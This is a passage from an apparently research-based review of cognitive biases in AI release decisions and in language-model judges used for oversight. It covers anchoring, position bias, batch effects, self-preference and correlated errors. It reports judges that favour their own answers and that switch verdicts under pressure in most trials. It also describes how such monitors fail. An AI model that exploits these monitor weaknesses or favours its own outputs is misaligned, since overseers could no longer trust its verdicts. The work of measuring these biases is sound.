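The mere-exposure effect makes people like something more after repeated contact with it. Critch cites a 1989 meta-analysis of 208 experiments that called the effect "robust and reliable", and suggests that developers who spend months with a system may come to believe it is safe. This assumes that people who like a system more will also judge it less risky. People who have used a model for months also have more evidence about it, so their growing trust may be justified. A company could check by giving the same test results to people who have never used the model and comparing both groups' forecasts with what happens.

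### Guessing what other people would accept

Release decisions also depend on guesses about other people, such as whether users would accept a risk or whether colleagues would object to it. In the false consensus effect, which is not on Critch's list, people who make a choice estimate that it is more common than people who chose differently estimate it to be. In Many Labs 2, Klein and colleagues described a situation with two possible responses, asked participants what share of others would choose each, and then asked for their own choice.

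In a supermarket scenario, people who chose the first option estimated that 69% of others would choose it too, while people who chose the second option estimated that 43% would choose the first (d = 1.18). In a scenario about a traffic ticket, the estimates were 72% and 49% (d = 0.95). More than 7,000 people answered each question. Both effects were larger than in the original 1977 study and were among the largest in the project.

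The word "false" may be unfair, though. People who know nothing about others' preferences can reasonably treat their own choice as a sample of one. Suppose someone starts out thinking that every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After observing n choices, of which k are for the first option, the best estimate of that option's share is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

A person whose only evidence is their own choice should therefore estimate that two-thirds of people chose the first option if they chose it themselves, and one-third if they chose the second. That 33-point gap is wider than the 26- and 24-point gaps in Many Labs 2. People usually know something about others, which should narrow the gap, so they may still have given their own choice too much weight, but the size of the effect does not prove that they did.

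Under the formula, two team members with opposite preferences should differ by only about 4 points in their estimates after asking 20 users. If they still differ by 20, they are probably giving their own views too much weight. Developers are also unusual users, and five colleagues with similar training provide less information than five strangers. Asking a small but varied group of users is therefore better than a long team discussion about what users would want.

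### Reviewing a decision after the result is known

After an incident, a company has to decide whether the people involved made a bad decision or a reasonable one that turned out badly. Two further biases missing from Critch's list affect these reviews. Outcome bias is judging a decision by its result rather than by what the decision-maker could have known. Hindsight bias is overestimating, once the result is known, how predictable it was.

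Outcome bias replicated well in a preregistered study, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023). The 692 participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Some participants read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed. All had to answer questions about the case correctly before judging the decision to operate.

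People rated the decision as better when the operation succeeded (d = 0.77 to 1.1, depending on whether the patient or the doctor had decided). The original 1988 experiment had only 20 participants, who each saw both outcomes, so its effect sizes are not directly comparable. Even people who said that outcomes should not count showed the bias (d = 0.64), although the margin of error for this group was wide. The bias may not extend to every kind of judgment. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* tested whether chance outcomes affect how ethical a decision seems, and its main test failed.

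In the heart case, everyone knew the risk was 8%, so the result was no evidence about the quality of the decision. Reviewers of an AI incident rarely know the true risk, so the result can help them estimate it. Suppose a reviewer thinks a release was equally likely to have had a 1% or a 20% chance of causing serious harm. If harm occurs, the probability that the risk was 20% rises from 50% to about 95%. If no harm occurs, it falls only to about 45%. A harmless release is therefore very weak evidence that the decision was sound, and a company that reviews only its failures will miss risky decisions that happened to end well.

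The evidence on hindsight bias is less consistent. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three replications of Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 study. One succeeded, with an average d of 0.60 among 890 people, but two later ones, from 2024 and 2025, failed. The team that ran the successful replication also repeated a 1977 study of how predictable scientific results seem once people have read them. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives an average d of 0.40 for that replication, which had 608 people. Hindsight bias probably exists, but its size seems to depend on the task.

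Companies can reduce both biases by reconstructing the file as it stood on the day of the decision and giving it to reviewers who don't know the outcome. Some of the files should cover releases that went well, or reviewers will guess that something went wrong. If the outcome is too well known to hide, the company needs a record of what people predicted beforehand.

### Warnings and training

In a 2025 review of human biases in AI safety, Davies and Roy-Stang distinguish remedies that people apply to their own thinking from remedies that organisations build into their decisions. An organisation could, for example, require a team to document several possible risks before choosing which safety mechanisms to work on.

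Relying on people to correct their own biases looks unpromising. *I knew it all along* describes a 1977 experiment in which hindsight bias persisted after Fischhoff told people about it and instructed them to avoid it. Warnings did not reduce anchoring either. In the heart study, people who rejected judging decisions by their outcomes still did so.

Unlike a warning, a training course needs to have benefits that last for months and transfer to problems different from the exercises. In the studies of health claims and planted targets described earlier, practice brought little lasting or general improvement, which is discouraging, although neither tested a debiasing course. A company that pays for training should test staff some months later on cases from their own work and compare them with colleagues who have not yet taken the course.

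### Thresholds fixed before the results

Before testing a model, a company can write down which results would stop its release. This makes it harder for people who want to release the model to decide afterwards that a bad result is acceptable. The closest well-studied practice is preregistration, in which scientists publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect data.

The evidence for preregistration is weaker than its popularity suggests. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, write that evidence that it prevents bias "has been lacking". Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, describes a 2026 study of 351 people who presented posters at conferences. Preregistration was unrelated to how expected they said their results were (a correlation of −0.01). The study did not randomly assign people to preregister,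 and it measured how expected the results felt rather than changes to the analysis. It is evidence against the idea that a written plan cures hindsight bias, but not against using one to show that a threshold was changed.

Maziarz argues in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* that preregistration makes it somewhat harder to manipulate an analysis or suppress a null result but leaves researchers' incentives unchanged. Committing to a test plan in advance likewise leaves an AI company's incentives unchanged if it loses money with every week of delay. If the company can choose the test conditions after seeing some results, it can technically meet almost any threshold. A model with a 50% chance of passing a test has an 88% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The plan therefore has to fix the number of attempts and the testing method as well as the pass mark, and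 name someone outside the project who must approve any change. Some changes will be legitimate, but the company should list them, as Many Labs 1 did.

### Outside reviewers and scored forecasts

Outside reviewers have not spent years on the project and are not used to trusting the model, so they should be less prone to escalation of commitment and the mere exposure effect. They may still be prone to outcome bias, since the participants in the heart study showed it despite being outsiders with nothing at stake. Reviewers should therefore judge the evidence before they learn the result or the team's verdict. Those who depend on the company for future work may share its incentives.

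A company can test its teams for optimism by scoring their forecasts, without asking anyone to compare themselves with the average. Team members give probabilities for events that will soon be settled, such as whether external testers will bypass a safeguard within a week, and the company later checks how often those events occurred. Suppose a team gives a 10% chance to each of 50 unrelated problems. About 5 should occur, give or take about 2 by chance. If 12 occur, the team is too optimistic. Reviewers can also use the written forecasts to see what people believed before an incident.

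A company can't score its forecasts of catastrophes this way, because it can't wait for enough catastrophes to occur. It has to rely on smaller failures, and a team that predicts those well may still be wrong about a kind of failure it has never seen.

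## Whether AI judges share the human biases

Developers can also use a language model as the judge. AI judges already label training data, score test results and screen agents' activity. Replacing people with AI judges could remove a bias, copy it or add a new one. An AI judge doesn't tire during long monitoring shifts and has no career that depends on the project, but it learned from text and ratings that people produced, so it may have picked up some of their biases.

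### How an AI judge reaches a verdict

An AI judge is usually an ordinary language model prompted with the task, one or more outputs to judge, the criteria, and the form the verdict should take. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), each judge read one answer and returned a score from 0 to 5, a decision to accept or reject, and a short rationale. Other judges compare two answers or score a batch of items in one prompt.

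An AI judge writes its verdict one word or word fragment at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it. When it reaches the score, it assigns a probability to each digit. An earlier score, the order of the answers or the other items in the batch can shift those probabilities.

### Earlier scores and wording

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested eight models on 20 fixed answers to tasks such as summarising a text or reviewing code. Some prompts also labelled the answer a revision and included its attempt number and a supposed earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark of 4, so it carried no information about the answer.

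Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when the prompt included these details. The effect size (d) reached 0.71 for a small Llama model and 0.67 for GPT-4.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed. Scores dropped by about 0.3 points on average for writing and factual questions but only 0.05 for code review.

The effect of an earlier score on an AI judge may differ from human anchoring, in which the estimate moves towards the number. On one creative-writing answer, GPT-4.1's probability of giving a 5 fell from 93% to almost zero when it saw an earlier score, and a score of 1.0 had nearly the same effect as one of 3.9. The model may have been responding to the answer's earlier rejection rather than to the number. On a summarisation answer, however, the number did matter. The experiment changed several lines of the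 prompt at once, so it can't separate anchoring from a response to the rejection.

Wrong labels also made errors harder to correct. GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 business messages that another model had mislabelled, and corrected 22% of them when the prompt left out the old label but only 11% when it included it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the drop in scores larger on the one answer where the researchers tried it. An instruction to ignore earlier scores did not help, though it did protect accuracy on a second set of messages. Deleting the earlier score from the prompt is simpler and more reliable.

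There is less evidence on framing. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cheung and colleagues in which framing shifted language models' answers to moral dilemmas by 45%, compared with 5% for people, but the study tested moral choices, not ratings. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which is closer to oversight work, found that scores shifted with the order of the levels in the rubric, the symbols used for the scores, and the reference answer. It recommends listing the best level first and supplying a reference answer with full marks, though sensitivity varied between models.

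### Which answer comes first

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports about 541,000 judgments from 21 AI judges. The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge without position bias would choose each position half the time. The least biased judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose its favoured position 50.2% of the time, and the most biased, the small model Qwen 3 8B, did so 69.2% of the time.

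Small and cheap models generally did worse, but a newer model was not reliably less biased than the one before it.

| Earlier and later model | Favoured position won, earlier model | Favoured position won, later model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 | 54.5% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini | 55.0% | 51.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.8% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 53.8% |

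Norman and colleagues switched off the reasoning that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro normally do before answering, which may have affected those figures.

A judge with a small average position bias can still give many unstable verdicts, because shifts towards the first and second positions cancel out. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) counted how often a judge chose the same position after the two summaries swapped places, and so switched to the other summary. With 1,200 pairs per judge, the rate ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

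Random noise can't explain a rate above 50%. If a judge picks answer A with probability p in either order, independently each time, its two verdicts disagree with probability

2p(1 − p)

which is never more than one half. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a rate of 55.4% across four families of open models and 78.8% for one of them, Gemma 2, so position must have influenced the verdicts.

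The bias also depends on the task. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured whichever summary came second, but in Norman and colleagues' tests it chose its favoured position only 54% of the time. A developer therefore has to measure the bias on the material the judge will score.

### A standard that shifts across a batch

In research on AI judges, "threshold priming" means a contrast effect in which good early items lower the scores of later ones. It is unrelated to priming with flags or banknotes. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, had four models score search results from 0 to 3. Each batch ended with the same moderately relevant texts, which followed either excellent texts or irrelevant ones. On a question about the life cycle of fleas, GPT-4o gave moderately relevant texts an average score of 0.88 after four excellent texts and 1.74 after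 four irrelevant ones. In batches of this length, GPT-4o showed the effect on nine of the ten topics. Llama 2 70B showed the opposite effect, assimilation, in the longest batches. Studies of human raters have also found both contrast and assimilation.

More recent models are also affected. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 accept or reject 30 research proposals in 200 random orders, giving 6,000 verdicts per judge. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Up to 3.4 points of this 6.4-point gap could occur without bias, because an accepted proposal cannot appear again in the same batch and the remaining ones are slightly worse on average. But after accounting for each proposal's quality, all three judges were still less likely to accept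 a proposal that followed an acceptance. Human loan reviewers show a similar pattern.

Grading items in batches is popular because it can cut the cost of processing text by more than 80% with little loss of overall accuracy, but individual verdicts are much less stable. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) graded 2,000 items per task in random batches of 25. With five small open models, regrouping the same items changed 11% to 22% of decisions about harmful comments and short exam answers. For four larger models, it changed 6% to 15%, so the effect seems to shrink with model size. On star ratings for reviews, an easier task, 3% to 4% of decisions changed.

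Small shifts in scores can change many decisions because many items lie close to the threshold. Suppose a share D of the variation in scores comes from the batch rather than the item. If scores follow a bell curve and half the items pass, the share of decisions that change between two random batches is

arccos(1 − D) / π

A D of only 1% changes 4.5% of decisions, and a D of 10% changes 14%.

Reordering a batch and taking a majority vote helps only partly, because the items still share a prompt. Votes over nine orders left more than half of the changes in place. *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) found that giving the judge a highly agreeable personality reduced the effect in all 16 tests of two Llama models but in none of the eight tests of GPT-3.5. The paper did not check whether the judgments became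 more accurate. Xie and Alanwar recommend a more practical approach, which is to grade ambiguous items one at a time and save money by storing the model's processing of the shared instructions.

### Length and style

Norman and colleagues report that answer length had almost no influence on the verdicts of 21 AI judges. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, whereas studies from around 2023 found large effects. The result is encouraging but rests on one set of instructions. The correlations are also surprisingly low, because even an unbiased judge should choose the longer answer somewhat more often if longer answers tend to be more complete. Developers should confirm the result with pairs of answers that differ only in padding.

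A reward model can also learn to favour length from labels that are merely noisy. When Wu randomly swapped half the labels, so that they carried no information about quality, the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 to 0.39.

The evidence on confident style is indirect. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found both people and AI judges favour signs of authority and attractive presentation.

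### Favouring its own answers

A judge that gives its own answers high scores may be biased, or its answers may be better. Early studies often could not separate these explanations. Comparing the judge's choices with known correct answers helps, but a judge that couldn't answer a question may also be bad at judging answers to it, so it may sometimes pick its own wrong answer by chance rather than because of bias.

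Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a comparison that earlier studies lacked. They measured how often a judge chose its own inferior answer, then replaced that answer with an equally inferior one from another model and measured again. In one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own inferior answers 39% of the time, only 7 percentage points more than it favoured comparable answers from other models. For Gemma 2 9B, the gap was 23 points. Only about half of the results they reproduced from earlier studies remained statistically significant in this comparison.

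Tests of self-preference in newer models have had mixed results. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) examined ten recent judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found no significant self-preference after controlling for answer quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own medical answers more favourably than outside judges did. The effect was slightly smaller when the judges could see model names than when the names were hidden. Self-preference therefore seems real for some judges and tasks, but raw scores exaggerate it.

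Judges can also favour answers from their own model family. Across 9,312 judgments in which no model scored its own answers, Awuni and colleagues found that a judge from the same family gave an answer 6.7 percentage points more support than other judges did. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since the judges assigned about twice the probability to each word fragment of same-family text, and accounting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%.

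### Giving way under pressure

Wu also ran the choice-blindness experiment on 15 AI judges, using 200 pairs of answers in each condition. After a judge chose an answer, the next message calmly described the other answer as its choice. Nine judges accepted the swap at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. People rarely noticed the swap in the equivalent experiment, but the judges had an advantage because their earlier reasoning was still in the prompt. When the first reply contained only a label, without its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%.

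Explicit pressure was far more effective. When the message correctly identified the judge's choice but pushed for the other answer, the typical judge switched to it 91% of the time. A developer should therefore record the first verdict and not let the system under review reply to it.

### Why human experiments don't transfer directly

The classic bias experiments and their typical results may be in a language model's training data, so the model could reproduce or avoid a bias because it was trained on the question. *Anchors in the Machine* therefore used Tversky and Kahneman's question about African countries in the United Nations only to check the method, and excluded it from the overall results. New scenarios provide better evidence, especially if they come from the judge's real work.

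Repeated answers are also a poor substitute for many participants. Asking one model the same question 1,000 times measures its response to that question precisely but gives little evidence about other models or questions. Kapetanovic and colleagues collected 185,271 usable responses but calculated their margins of error from the 20 texts. Their effect sizes cannot be compared with those from Many Labs, because the variation comes from repeated runs and different texts rather than from different people.

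A single demonstration that "language models show anchoring" is weak evidence, because results vary widely with the set-up and researchers can easily try hundreds of prompts and publish the one that works. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested anchoring in 2,430 set-ups that differed in which of nine models they used, the questions, the prompts and the treatment of outliers. On an anchoring index where 0 means no effect and 1 means that estimates move as far as the anchors do, people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below 0, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. Vaccaro recommends that researchers register their prompts and models in advance.

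### One judge's errors, and several judges' errors

When a company uses a single AI judge, that judge's quirks affect every item, whereas the quirks of one human rater among 500 affect only a small part of the data. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 judges on school essays scored from 0 to 1,000, and their average severity differed by up to 219 points. Replacing a judge with another version of the same model also changed severity in all five cases tested, by as much as 133 points, so a routine update could look like a sudden change in essay quality.

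Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ (rho), together they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five open models, which makes the ten worth about 3.5. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth fewer than five.

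The strongest models were more accurate but shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on a standard set of comparisons. If their errors were independent, a majority of the three would be right 98% of the time. The majority was actually right 93% of the time, because the models' errors correlated at 0.56. Using different companies' models made little difference, since errors correlated at 0.42 between providers and 0.40 among Google's models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more shared errors among models from one developer, but it also found more shared errors among accurate models.

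Mixing strong and weak models produced more varied errors, though not always better verdicts. A panel of 11 mixed judges did slightly worse than the three leading models on the standard set (91.5% against 93.3%) and slightly better on the safety set (71.3% against 68.0%). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and language models were often wrong on the same items, so using a different kind of judge may not help.

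### Corrections that teach the judge its own mistakes

Feeding people's corrections back into an AI judge's prompt can hide its errors. Suppose a judge is wrong about 20 answers in 100. Reviewers see its verdicts, correct eight of the mistakes, and accept the other 12. The judge's verdicts now match the reviewed labels 92% of the time, although its true accuracy is 80%. The 12 remaining mistakes also enter the prompt as examples of good judging.

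*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns about this loop but does not measure how much damage several rounds would do. The results for GPT-4.1 suggest that having a second AI judge make the corrections would not avoid the problem if that judge can see the first judge's label.

### Which checks are worth running

Swapping the order of two answers is an easy way to catch position bias. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) describes the strict version, in which a judge counts as correct only if it picks the better answer in both orders. A judge that guesses at random will still be consistent on half the pairs and correct in both orders on a quarter. Keeping only consistent verdicts is likely to discard many of the close calls, and in the data from Awuni and colleagues it would discard more than half of the verdicts. Developers should send important inconsistent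 pairs to a person rather than drop them. Swapping also does not address a preference for familiar text.

Repeating the question in the same order is much less useful. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had a repeat reliability of 0.99 but was also the most position-biased judge. Paraphrasing the prompt can reveal that a judge depends on particular words, but a judge can give stable answers that are wrong. In Xie and Alanwar's study, one exam answer got the same wrong grade when they reworded the instructions, but the right grade when it was graded alone. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out more generally that checking for agreement can't detect an error that the models consistently share.

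Finding such errors requires labels that don't come from a model. The best source is people who label items without seeing any AI score. Labelling is slow, and people find it hard to rate a long answer with a single number. They also tend to change their criteria as they grade. It is easier for them to compare answers or list the facts a good answer must contain, and neither task reveals the judge's verdict. Developers should keep some of the labelled items out of the judge's examples and prompt tuning, because agreement with labels that shaped the judge is weak evidence that the judge is accurate. With 400 reserved items and 80% agreement, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points.

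The raw agreement rate can flatter a judge. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If 90% of items are safe, a judge that calls everything safe agrees with people 90% of the time but has a kappa of zero. The test items should also resemble the judge's real work. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on one of Norman and colleagues' tests and close to last on another.

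Rescoring a small set of fixed items after each update can show whether the judge's scoring has shifted. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts between versions, and detecting the smallest shift took about 100. Recalibrating the scores removed a false decline of 133 points, but it could not correct a judge that ranked the essays in the wrong order.
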